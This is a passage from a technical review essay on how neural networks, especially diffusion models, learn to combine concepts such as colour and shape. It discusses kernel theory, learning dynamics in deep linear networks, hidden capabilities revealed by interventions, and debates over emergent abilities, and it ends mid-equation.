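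To estimate $L(p)$, Marty and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time and added up their excess loss as the amount of data grew. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples, so using simplicity to explain why networks learn some features quickly would be circular. Using it to predict which feature a network will use when several are available is not circular, because the estimates came from data with only one useful feature. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate feature, so it predicts sudden switches, but the networks changed over gradually. The theory is also about the size of the training set, and a network that relies on one feature when trained on little data won't necessarily learn that feature first when trained on a lot.

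### When does a compositional representation generalize?

Ren and colleagues hypothesize that compositional generalization roughly requires a representation that encodes colour and shape separately. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) shows that even if training produces such a representation, it may not be enough.

They study kernel models, in which the representation stays fixed and only a final linear layer learns, so $K$ never changes. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many attributes the inputs share, as in the calculation with $a$, $b$ and $c$. They then prove that the model's response to a new combination must be a sum of values for the attributes and partial combinations that appeared in training. With two attributes, this is just

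$$f(x) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values of the attributes. For training examples, the model can add a third term for the exact combination, so it can memorize any answers at all. That term is no use for a new combination.

A kernel model with the earlier similarities (1, 0.6 and 0.4) has learned the codes of the first three objects in Toy256 and must now predict the code of the red circle. For the colour digit, the target is $+1$ and the model predicts 0.24, so it gets the digit right, but only narrowly. For the XOR digit, the target is $-1$ and the model predicts 1.29. Changing blue to red raised this digit from 0 to 1, and so did changing the box to a circle, so a model that adds up the effects of attributes predicts a 1 for the red circle too.

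The colour prediction is too small because the model used part of its weights to memorize the training combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. If the representation contained only the separate attributes, with similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the prediction would be exactly 1.

They worked out the size of the leak for a task in which two items each have a hidden value and the model must predict the sum. On new pairs, the model predicts the true sum multiplied by

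$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

where $S$ is the share of the representation that encodes each single item, and $p$ is the number of items that appear in training with every possible partner. (The formula assumes that the hidden values average zero, both overall and among those $p$ items.) If $S = 0.4$, which leaves 0.2 for exact combinations, then $m$ is 0.67 for $p = 1$ and 0.89 for $p = 4$. More varied training reduces the leak.

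Deep networks trained on pairs of images behaved much as the theory predicts. Convolutional networks that added the values of two digits gave answers too close to zero on new pairs. The answers improved when the training set contained more combinations. They also improved when the digits were further apart in the image, which made the network's representations of the two digits more separate. ResNets and vision transformers showed noisier versions of these effects.

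A different failure occurs when an attribute happens to predict the answer in the training data. In one task, a context signal indicated which of two features to use. When many combinations were left out of training, the context alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the training cases. Convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers all scored below chance on unseen combinations, but above chance when fewer combinations were left out. The preference for simple functions hurts generalization here because relying on context alone is simpler than the true rule.

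These kernel models cannot learn some rules, whatever the training data. One example is transitive equivalence (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C), because no sum of separate values for two items can express whether they are equivalent. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) had already reported in a workshop paper, *The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism*, that networks can generalize on this task if their representations change during training.

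## In what order are concepts learned?

The simplest network whose internal representation changes during training is a deep linear network with two layers. It multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by a second table, with nothing nonlinear in between. A single table could compute the same outputs, but it would learn differently. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used such networks to explain how children's knowledge develops. Children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones. They also sometimes believe false things they cannot have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones.

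### Strong patterns come first

The network receives an item and has to predict its properties. This table is a slightly larger version of an example from Saxe and colleagues:

| Item | Grows | Moves | Roots | Flies | Swims | Bark | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

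Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, splits such a table into patterns. Each pattern links some items to some properties and has a strength $s$, its singular value. The strongest pattern here is what all four items have in common ($s = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$). The next one separates animals from plants ($s = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$). Of the two weaker patterns, both with $s = 1$, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from the rose.

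Let $a$ be the strength with which the network has learned a pattern so far. If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, each pattern develops independently of the others:

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

Here $\tau$ sets the time scale, and $s - a$ is the part that the network still has to learn. The factor $a$ comes from depth. The gradient for each table of weights contains the other table, so while both are close to zero, neither can change quickly. The solution is an S-shaped curve that rises from a small starting value $a_0$ to $s$:

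$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

The network has learned half of a pattern at time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/a_0 - 1)$, so it learns stronger patterns first. With $a_0 = 0.001$, this happens at $1.5\tau$ for the shared pattern, $2.2\tau$ for the distinction between animals and plants, and $3.5\tau$ for the finer distinctions.

A network with only one table follows $\tau\,da/dt = s - a$ instead. If it starts from zero, it learns half of every pattern by the same time, whether the pattern is strong or weak. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* draws the same contrast for networks that learn over successive generations.

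Because the network learns patterns at different speeds, it can temporarily make a false prediction. Its prediction for whether a salmon flies is the sum of what each pattern contributes. Once learned, the pattern shared by all items contributes 0.25, because one item in four flies. The pattern for animals adds another 0.25, because flying is more common among animals, and the pattern that separates the canary from the salmon contributes −0.5. These sum to zero, the correct value, but the network learns the negative contribution last. With the values above, the prediction climbs to about 0.38 at $2.6\tau$ and then falls back to zero. Gradient descent reduces the total error over all items and properties, and the fastest way to do that can temporarily increase the error on one of them. In the network with one table, the three contributions grow in proportion, so they sum to zero throughout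 learning.

Early on, when the network has learned only the shared pattern, it gives every item a 0.25 chance of flying. This is the optimal constant solution that Rubruck and colleagues found in the first phase of training.

Saxe and colleagues also analysed data generated by a branching family tree, in which properties change at random along the branches. Broader distinctions had larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns them earlier. The network may never distinguish a weak enough pattern from noise, but the threshold is low. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, it can pick out a group of 40 items that share 40 properties, provided those properties are sufficiently rarer elsewhere. The theory matches children's development qualitatively, predicting the order of learning and the shape of the curves but not how many months a child needs.

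### When details come before the whole

Image generators can learn in what looks like the opposite order. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It is trained to predict the noise that researchers have added to real images. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with about 120 million parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its first images were textures. After 10,000 training steps, it produced shapes resembling objects or parts of objects, but the whole image did not yet make sense. A similar model for text formed plausible short phrases after training on a billion tokens, and longer coherent passages only after about ten billion.

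Their theory uses an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into a string of lower-level symbols in one of $m$ ways, over several levels. A model needs about $m$ times as much data to learn the rules one level higher. Higher-level rules connect distant parts of the sequence, which produces weaker correlations that take more examples to distinguish from chance.

In both theories, therefore, networks learn the strongest statistical patterns first. These patterns are the broadest distinctions in a family tree and the local rules in a grammar. The broad-to-fine order follows from how Saxe's data are organized and need not hold for other data.

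### Why combined abilities appear late

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, made their own images because photographs do not come with a list of the concepts that generated them. Each image shows a single object that is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Their diffusion model received three numbers, one for each concept, instead of a caption, so its failures could not come from errors in processing language.

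Okawa and colleagues trained their model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. (The paper lists the last class as small blue circles, but this conflicts with the distances it reports.) The other four combinations of size, color and shape were out-of-distribution. They define concept distance as the number of concepts in which two combinations differ. Large blue triangles, small red triangles and small blue circles are each one concept away from the nearest training combination, and small blue triangles are two away.

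After every epoch, the model generated 50 images for each combination, and three classifiers labelled their shape, colour and size. The model learned the training combinations first, then those at distance 1, and finally the small blue triangle. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth epoch, but the objects stayed mostly red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. The model began to draw blue objects at distance 1 around epoch 20 and, quite suddenly, small blue triangles around epoch 40.

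Okawa and colleagues attribute the suddenness to their accuracy score, which multiplies the probabilities that the three classifiers give to the requested values. If each probability is 0.5, the score is 0.13, and if each is 0.9, it is 0.73. The model got the shape and size of small blue triangles right early on, but the score stayed low until it also got the colour right. The average of the three probabilities rose smoothly.

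Some of the jump therefore comes from the choice of score. The choice is reasonable, since a red triangle doesn't satisfy a request for a blue one. But the product cannot explain why the model learned to make this triangle blue so much later than the other objects.

They also offer a simple calculation. Suppose a task needs $n$ separate skills, and at each step the model has a probability $p$ of acquiring each skill it still lacks. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

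$$P(t) = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, this passes one half at step 14 for one skill, step 31 for three and step 53 for ten. The delay grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so once a model has a few skills, many combinations can follow soon after.

The formula explains why an ability appears late better than why it appears suddenly. With one skill, the probability rises from 10% to 90% between steps 2 and 45. With ten, the same rise takes longer, from step 31 to step 89, but the curve looks more abrupt because it stays flat for the first 30 steps.

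The calculation also assumes that skills are independent and that the model never forgets one. Okawa and colleagues found forgetting in another experiment, where one concept value occurred only in triangles. When asked for circles with that value, the model drew triangles. Further training on one of the missing combinations did not correct this, and in some runs the model lost concepts it had already learned.

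### Plotting outputs in concept space

Concept distance does not predict which of two concepts a model will learn first. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for the answer in the data. Suppose a process $\mathcal{G}$ turns a list of independently varying concept values $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ into an image, and is invertible, so the image determines the list. The concept space is the set of all such lists, with one axis for each concept. For images of circles that vary in colour and size, the concept space is a plane, and the four combinations of red or blue with large or small are the corners of a rectangle.

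A model has the capability to alter a concept if it can start from any combination of concepts in the training set and produce an image of the combination that differs only in that concept. Park and colleagues do not specify how an experimenter must get the model to produce the image, so a model can have a capability that ordinary prompts do not reveal.

The concept signal measures how strongly the image responds to a concept:

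$$\sigma_i = \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i} \right|$$

Park and colleagues varied the signal for colour by changing the contrast between red and blue. In their strongest example, red averages $(0.9, 0.1, 0.1)$ in the red, green and blue channels, and blue averages $(0.1, 0.1, 0.9)$. For a weak signal, they used a greyish red, $(0.6, 0.4, 0.4)$, and a greyish blue, $(0.4, 0.4, 0.6)$. If a circle covers 100 pixels, swapping its colour changes the image by a total squared difference of 128 in the strong case and 8 in the weak one. The model trains on squared error, so confusing the two colours adds sixteen times as much to the loss when the contrast is strong.

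The definition depends on the units of $z$. If we measure colour by its channel values, the derivative is the same for both pairs, because changing a channel value by 0.1 always changes each pixel by 0.1. The derivative matches what the experiments varied only if $z_i$ runs from 0 at one class to 1 at the other. The signal can also differ between parts of concept space. For example, colour has a stronger signal in large circles than in small ones, because more pixels change.

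The main experiments used 32 × 32 pixel images of circles at random positions, with 2,048 images for each combination of colour and size. Park and colleagues trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on small blue ones. A separate classifier, which was 100% accurate on held-out images, estimated the colour and size of each generated circle. At every checkpoint, they averaged the classifier's probabilities over 32 images in each of five runs. This gave one point in concept space for each requested combination, and the points for successive checkpoints form a path.

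### The stronger signal wins at first

Park and colleagues measured the speed of learning by counting the gradient steps until a concept reached 80% accuracy on the unseen small blue circles. Increasing the colour contrast made the model learn colour in fewer steps, and increasing the size difference did the same for size.

The relative strength of the two signals also changed the learning path. When the colour signal was stronger, requests for small blue circles first produced something close to large blue circles, and when the size signal was stronger, they first produced something close to small red ones. The path then turned, often sharply, towards the correct corner. With very unequal signals, it came closer to the wrong corner and turned later.

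Park and colleagues call the early phase concept memorization. Every blue circle in the training set is large, so a model that has learned to respond to "blue" but not yet to "small" can do well on the training data by drawing a large circle whenever the request includes blue. The classifier compares only colour and size, so the term does not mean that the model copies a particular training image. If training stops in this phase, the model produces a familiar combination when given a new request. The turn in concept space showed when the phase ended, which was not visible in the loss and accuracy curves.

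Park and colleagues wrote an equation to reproduce the paths, with a target that moves from the wrong corner to the right one. The equation describes the detour but doesn't derive it from gradient descent.

They repeated the experiment with background colour as a third concept. The model again learned object colour, size and background colour in order of signal strength. In one setting, two unseen combinations had not reached the correct corner after 80,000 steps.

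Like the singular value in Saxe's theory, concept signal indicates how much error a network can remove by learning something. But the singular value also reflects how often a pattern occurs, while concept signal describes only the size of the change in the image. Park and colleagues ruled out the effect of frequency by giving every training combination the same number of images, but frequency does matter in general. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of large blue circles from 0 to 300, and about 10 were enough for the model to start changing colours. In a similar test with large red triangles, the model learned to change shape only once their number passed a threshold. A rare concept with a strong signal may therefore be learned later than a common one with a weaker signal.

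### Triangles that are always red

Real captions often leave out details, such as the "red" in "red strawberry", because strawberries are usually red. Park and colleagues show an image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. To study the effect of such omissions, they trained models on 1,000 images each of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles. They then asked the models for blue triangles with the full prompt.

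Masking "red" in more prompts increased the number of steps the models needed to reach 80% accuracy. As masking increased, the triangles they produced also shifted from blue through purple to red. When every "red" was masked, the models produced only red triangles. They had no example that separated the triangle's shape from its colour, so they learned red as part of the meaning of "triangle".

Park and colleagues summarize this with a path that runs downhill on

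$$L(z_1, z_2) = \big((1 - s\alpha) - z_1\big)^2 + (1 - z_2)^2$$

where $z_1$ is colour (0 for red, 1 for blue), $z_2$ is shape (1 for a triangle), $\alpha$ is the percentage of masked prompts and $s = 0.01$ (unrelated to the singular values above). The path for a blue triangle ends at $z_1 = 1 - 0.01\alpha$, so half-masked prompts lead to purple. The equation builds in the shift instead of explaining it, and it does not fit every run. It predicts that no model reaches 80% blue once more than a fifth of the prompts are masked. With 50% masked, three of five runs did fail within 2,000 steps under ordinary prompts, but the other two succeeded.

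A more general kind of omission can do more damage. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, dropped each factor from the training prompts with 10% probability, whichever combination the image showed. Their diffusion model then failed on several unseen combinations, even though the test prompts were complete. Replacing exact values with categories, such as "red" for a precise hue, also made generalization less stable. Making both changes together did the most harm, and the resulting prompts most resemble ordinary captions.

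### Natural images and unknown factors

Both groups at Tanaka's laboratory tested their ideas on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for features such as hair colour and smiling. Okawa and colleagues used gender, smiling and hair colour. Accuracy generally rose at distance 1 before distance 2, but one unseen combination improved before the training combinations did. They attributed this to the larger number of women in the data, which makes it another case where frequency changed the order of learning.

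Park and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 images each of smiling men, unsmiling men and unsmiling women, then asked it for smiling women. Its outputs first resembled unsmiling women, then moved towards smiling women. The main text presents this as successful generalization, but the appendix reports that the model had not fully generalized after two million steps. As the outputs improved on one attribute, they also tended to get worse on the other. When the researchers asked another model for women with hats, it mostly kept drawing women without them, although interventions inside the model could produce the hats.

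The results on face photographs cannot confirm that concept signal caused this order. Park and colleagues expected gender to have the stronger signal, but they call the signal "intractable to compute" for these photographs because the process that generated them is unknown. Inferring the signal from which concept the model learned first would be circular.

We could try to estimate the signal for a concept such as gender by comparing the average image of each labelled group, but that would mix it with the signals for anything that varies along with gender, such as hair length or make-up. We can compute singular values without labels, but the patterns they measure need not match concepts that people would name. We could also train a network on each concept separately, as Marty and colleagues did with colour, shape and watermarks, and use the results to predict the order. We would still have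 to choose the concepts and find data that isolate them.

Large datasets make that choice harder. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats captions as noisy descriptions of concept values and acknowledges that a concept space may leave out some of the world's compositional structure. Farid and colleagues describe the factors in web-scale models as "unknown or entangled".

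Their experiments test how far the results on new combinations depend on the kind of model by comparing diffusion models with MaskGIT, which predicts an image as a set of discrete codes, on simple shapes, faces and synthetic video. Diffusion models learned the unseen combinations by the end of training, while MaskGIT did much worse, particularly at distance 2. Most of the difference disappeared when a model similar to MaskGIT predicted continuous values instead of discrete codes. So longer training does not necessarily take a model from distance 1 to distance 2.

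How suddenly performance improved also depended on the model's design. Diffusion models usually work on a compressed version of each image. When Farid and colleagues used a compressor trained to produce continuous codes, performance on new combinations of concepts improved gradually. When they used a compressor trained to produce discrete codes, performance improved more abruptly, although the final results were similar. The task combined the same concepts in both cases, so the number of concepts cannot be the only reason for a sudden jump.

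They also trained two versions of a video model, one diffusion and one discrete, on real driving scenes, leaving out two combinations of time of day and turning direction. The models had to infer both factors from the preceding frames alone. The diffusion version matched the left-out combinations between two and a half and just over three times as often as the discrete version, which seemed to fall back on combinations from training. The diffusion version's accuracy was still modest.

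## Can a model combine concepts before its outputs show it?

When diffusion models were prompted during training for small blue circles, which they had never seen, their outputs first moved towards a familiar combination and then turned towards the correct one. Park and colleagues claim that by this turn the model can already combine colour and size, even though it still draws the wrong circle. They call this a hidden capability because intervening on the model's inputs or internal activity can elicit it before ordinary prompts do.

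The claim uses cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. Someone who speaks two languages but uses only one at work is competent in both, even if colleagues don't know it. Park and colleagues give an example from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Models did poorly on several of its tasks until researchers prompted them to reason step by step, so the first scores understated what the same models could do.

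### Three ways to request a small blue circle

The diffusion model receives each request as a few numbers for colour and size. A small embedding module turns them into an internal vector $h$, which the main network uses as it removes noise from the image. In the model chosen for this experiment, colour had a weaker signal than size, so the model learned "small" before "blue". Park and colleagues tested checkpoints of this model with three kinds of request:

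1. **Ordinary prompts** use the same kind of numbers as in training, such as $(0.4, 0.4, 0.6)$ for the greyish blue.
2. **Overprompting** exaggerates the colour, up to an almost pure blue, $(0.05, 0.05, 0.95)$.
3. **Linear latent intervention** leaves the prompt alone and changes the internal vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}$$

Here $h_{\text{blue}}$ is the part of $h$ along a "blue" direction, which the experimenters found by embedding the almost pure blue color. They found $h_{\text{large}}$ in a similar way. They tried four values each of $\alpha$, up to 4, and $\beta$, up to 1.

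Ordinary prompts reached about 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some of the five runs and failed in the others. Both interventions succeeded in every run from about 6,000 steps, around the time of the turn.

The comparison slightly favours the interventions because, for overprompting, Park and colleagues tried five colours at each checkpoint, including the ordinary blue, and reported the best result. But this selection can't explain the difference between consistent failure and near-perfect accuracy.

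A similar gap appeared in the five runs with "red" hidden in half of the prompts for red triangles. Three of these runs failed under ordinary prompts, but overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps.

They also tried classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that predicts the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, but it helped only after the turn in the learning path.

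### Moving the final embedding module into earlier checkpoints

Park and colleagues suggest that the model learns in two phases. The main network first learns to draw the new combination when it receives a suitable internal vector. The embedding module then learns to produce that vector from an ordinary prompt.

To test this, they put the final checkpoint's embedding module into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, ordinary prompts then produced small blue circles at about the same time as the other interventions began to work. The main network in those runs was evidently ready before the original module could give it the right input. In other runs the swap failed. It can't help if the final module never learned to handle the ordinary prompt, and the main text claims success only for runs in which the final model responded to ordinary prompts. The appendix concludes more cautiously that the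 embedding module and the main network "might" play separate roles in some runs.

A successful swap also combines parts from different points in training. The early network draws the circle, but it uses a module that was trained to the end. The result therefore shows where the early model fell short, but it doesn't show that the complete model at 6,000 steps had everything it needed.

### Women with hats

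The gap between competence and performance can last much longer. In the CelebA experiment that excluded women with hats from training, ordinary requests for them still mostly failed after two million steps. But when Park and colleagues intervened on the model's internal activity, accuracy on this combination rose at around 500,000 steps.

They conclude that the ability can remain hidden for an arbitrarily long time. This makes their hypothesis hard to refute. One successful intervention is enough to show that the model has the ability, even if no ordinary prompt ever elicits it, but if every intervention fails, the researchers may just not have found the right one. We also can't predict from a hidden capability when, or whether, ordinary prompts will start to work.

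### Does the intervention reveal the ability or supply it?

Pushing a model towards blue might supply part of the ability being tested. Park and colleagues reply that the same interventions fail before the turn. If the push were enough by itself, it should work at any checkpoint, so something in the model must change at around 6,000 steps.

That change could still be gradual. Suppose the model has learned to draw small circles but responds only weakly to the requested colour, so that when the request changes from red to blue, the drawn colour moves only a fraction $r$ of the way. Ordinary red $(0.6, 0.4, 0.4)$ and ordinary blue $(0.4, 0.4, 0.6)$ differ by 0.2 in the red and blue channels. The exaggerated prompt uses an almost pure blue, which differs from ordinary red by 0.55, or 2.75 times as much. If the classifier counts a circle as blue once its colour is more than halfway from ordinary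 red to ordinary blue, ordinary prompts need $r > 0.5$, but the exaggerated prompt needs only $r > 0.5/2.75 \approx 0.18$.

If $r$ grew slowly, exaggerated prompts would fail at first and then succeed well before ordinary ones. If $r$ stopped at 0.4 in some runs, ordinary prompts would never succeed in those runs. This matches the main pattern without a separate hidden stage. The latent intervention is not an independent check, because it also strengthens the blue part of the request. Even the module swap fits this explanation, since the final module might turn an ordinary blue into a stronger signal.

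Interventions can also make a network work in ways it normally doesn't. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common intervention methods push internal activity outside its natural range. Often this is harmless, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate pathways that ordinary inputs never activate, even when the network still gives the expected answer.

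Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this risk in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by planting such pathways, which stayed silent on every test prompt. They then searched for effective interventions on a task of choosing between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways were of the kinds that are easier to detect, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through them. In unmodified models, the share of successful interventions that showed signs of relying on unusual activity in individual units was at most 0.8% for GPT-2 and Pythia, but about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B in one restricted search on a grammar task. The detection method can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range, so the low figures don't rule those out.

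Liu and Chen want to know how the model normally works, so they consider an answer misleading if it comes through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Park and colleagues are looking for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach, so for them such a pathway could count as a discovery. Their experiments are good evidence that the model can draw small blue circles when researchers intervene, but weaker evidence that it later draws them the same way without intervention.

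### Is the change really sudden?

Park and colleagues also argue that the ability appears suddenly, and compare this to a phase transition. Researchers had already made a similar claim about large language models, reporting "emergent abilities" that are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the choice of measure creates most of these jumps.

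Okawa and colleagues' image score had the same effect because it multiplied three probabilities. If a model gets each of five tokens right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, its accuracy on the whole answer is $p^5$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Small tests add to the effect, since a model with 3% accuracy has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 20 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers, they found smooth improvement. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

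Some jumps remain even with a better measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice tests and still found that performance improved only once the training loss fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps. By their threshold, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing emergence.

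For the small blue circles, requiring two concepts at once can't explain much of the jump, because the model learned size first. The classifier might explain much of it, because it was trained on distinct reds and blues. If the circles drifted slowly from red through purple to blue, its probability for "blue" could stay near zero and then rise abruptly. Measuring the colour of the circles' pixels directly would test this.

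A sharp turn in concept space doesn't require a sudden change either. If accuracy on size and colour both rise along smooth S-shaped curves, but colour rises later, the path first goes up and then across. For example, let

$$\text{size}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-3)}}, \qquad \text{colour}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-9)}}$$

with $t$ in thousands of steps. At step 6,000, size accuracy is 95% and colour accuracy is 5%, so the path passes close to the wrong corner and turns there, although neither curve jumps.

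*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claim of emergence survives changes of measure, test data and prompt, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. Park and colleagues varied the prompts but scored all the images with a classifier. Their evidence that interventions work before ordinary prompts do is stronger than their evidence for a phase transition, because they used the same measure for both interventions and ordinary prompts.

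Differences between runs can also make a gradual change look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, even under a continuous measure. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but a single run at each size could suggest a sudden jump. In the circle experiment, some runs also succeeded with ordinary prompts while others failed, but five runs are too few to tell whether there are two distinct groups.

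### How this differs from grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only much later. Researchers usually study it in tasks such as modular arithmetic. Park and colleagues see the same kind of delay in their models, but they point out that their test images are out-of-distribution. They also find that the ability appears suddenly even when they intervene inside the model, whereas researchers have found that in grokking the internal solution builds up gradually before test accuracy rises.

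The difference in test data is partly a matter of degree. A sum left out of training, such as 17 + 45, also combines familiar parts in a new way. But 17 and 45 each appear in many other training sums, whereas every blue circle in training is large and every small circle is red.

The contrast between gradual and sudden learning is less certain, because studies of grokking track the solution as it forms inside the network, while the interventions on the diffusion model test whether the finished image is correct. An internal measure might show that the diffusion model also improves gradually before the interventions succeed.

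### Hidden abilities in larger models

Several recent papers look for similar gaps in pretrained models. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) extracts concept prototypes from a diffusion model and combines them to guide the model towards unseen combinations. It argues that the model already encodes these combinations, but the method combines the prototypes itself, so part of the ability to compose them may come from the method rather than the model.

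In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that language models encode but don't express. They measured knowledge by how often a correct answer ranks above a wrong one, and compared rankings based on the models' output probabilities with those of a probe trained on internal activity. Across three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average (range 14% to 57%). On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence of hidden information, but recognizing a supplied correct answer is easier than producing it.

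Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, came closer to testing for a hidden ability. They compared models trained to reason at length with the base models they came from. Wherever the two would choose different tokens, they added one of a few vectors to the base model's internal activity. This closed about 76% of the gap between the two models' scores on mathematics tests when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but only 11% when it had been trained on another model's worked solutions.

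The low second figure shows that the method can't supply just any missing ability. The failures before the turn show the same for the method used with the circles. However, the base model had considerable help, because the experimenters trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices and also used that model to decide when to apply them.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a clear case of a model that has a representation but lacks the related ability. Adding a direction taken from a base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, or reconsider its earlier steps, but adding it to the base model did not.

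Further training can also bring out an ability, but this makes it even harder to tell whether the model already had it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that training language models on examples of a task let weaker models do better than chance, and that with more examples, even weaker models could do so. A few examples might mainly show a model how to use what it has already learned, while many could teach it the task, and the results show no clear boundary between the two.

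## Why can performance on new combinations improve, worsen and improve again?

Park and colleagues described the path of the small blue circles with an equation that already included the detour. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) derived a detour from gradient descent by reducing the problem to one simple enough to solve.

### Copying instead of drawing

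In concept space, a good image generator's output matches its input. If the request is "small, blue", a classifier should label the image "small, blue". Yang and colleagues therefore leave out the images and train a network to copy a list of $d$ numbers, which they call the structured identity mapping task.

The training data form $s$ clusters. Cluster $p$ has its centre on axis $p$, at a distance $\mu_p$ from the origin, and its examples scatter around the centre with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ along axis $i$. Any axes beyond the first $s$ contain only zeros. The test point is the sum of the centres:

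$$\hat x = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_s, 0, \dots, 0)$$

In the circles example, the first axis is size (0 for large, 2 for small) and the second is colour (0 for red, 1 for blue). The training clusters are small red circles at $(2, 0)$ and large blue circles at $(0, 1)$, and the test point is the small blue circle at $(2, 1)$. Yang and colleagues sometimes add a cluster at the origin, which would be large red circles, but the calculations below leave it out. The distance $\mu$ represents concept signal, which is stronger for size than for colour, and the spread $\sigma$ represents the diversity of the data.

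### With one layer, the path bends but never turns back

The simplest model is a single table of weights, $f(x) = Wx$, and the correct solution is the identity matrix. With squared error and plenty of data, training depends only on the average squared value of each coordinate:

$$a_k = \sigma_k^2 + \frac{\mu_k^2}{s}$$

The division by $s$ is there because only one cluster in $s$ has its centre away from zero on axis $k$. When the steps are very small, the weights follow

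$$\frac{dw_{kk}}{dt} = a_k(1 - w_{kk}), \qquad \frac{dw_{ki}}{dt} = -a_i w_{ki} \quad (i \neq k)$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. If the weights start close to zero, output $k$ at the test point is

$$f_k(t) = \mu_k\,(1 - e^{-a_k t})$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$ on both axes, the model learns size at a rate of 2.0025 and colour at a rate of 0.5025. It reaches 90% of the correct size at $t = 1.15$, when it has reached only 44% of the correct colour. It reaches 90% of the correct colour at $t = 4.58$. The path therefore bends towards the small red cluster. But each coordinate rises steadily to its target without affecting the other, so the output always gets closer to the test point.

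This model already explains why the stronger signal dominates at first and why learning slows down at the end. The formula also shows why more diverse data can speed up the learning of a concept. In an experiment with centres at distances 1 and 2, Yang and colleagues increased the spread along the weaker direction until the model learned that direction first. However, the formula requires a spread of more than 1.22 for this. The small red cluster would then scatter so widely along the colour axis that the small blue test point would be less than one standard deviation from its centre, so the test combination would hardly be new.

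### With two layers, the directions affect each other

Yang and colleagues next analysed $f(x) = UU^\top x$, which applies the weights $U$ twice, so that $W = UU^\top$. In two dimensions, $W$ has three distinct entries. The entry $w_{11}$ is how strongly the output size responds to the requested size, and $w_{22}$ does the same for colour. The off-diagonal entry $w_{12}$ is how strongly the output colour responds to the requested size, or the output size to the requested colour. It should be zero. The entries follow

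$$
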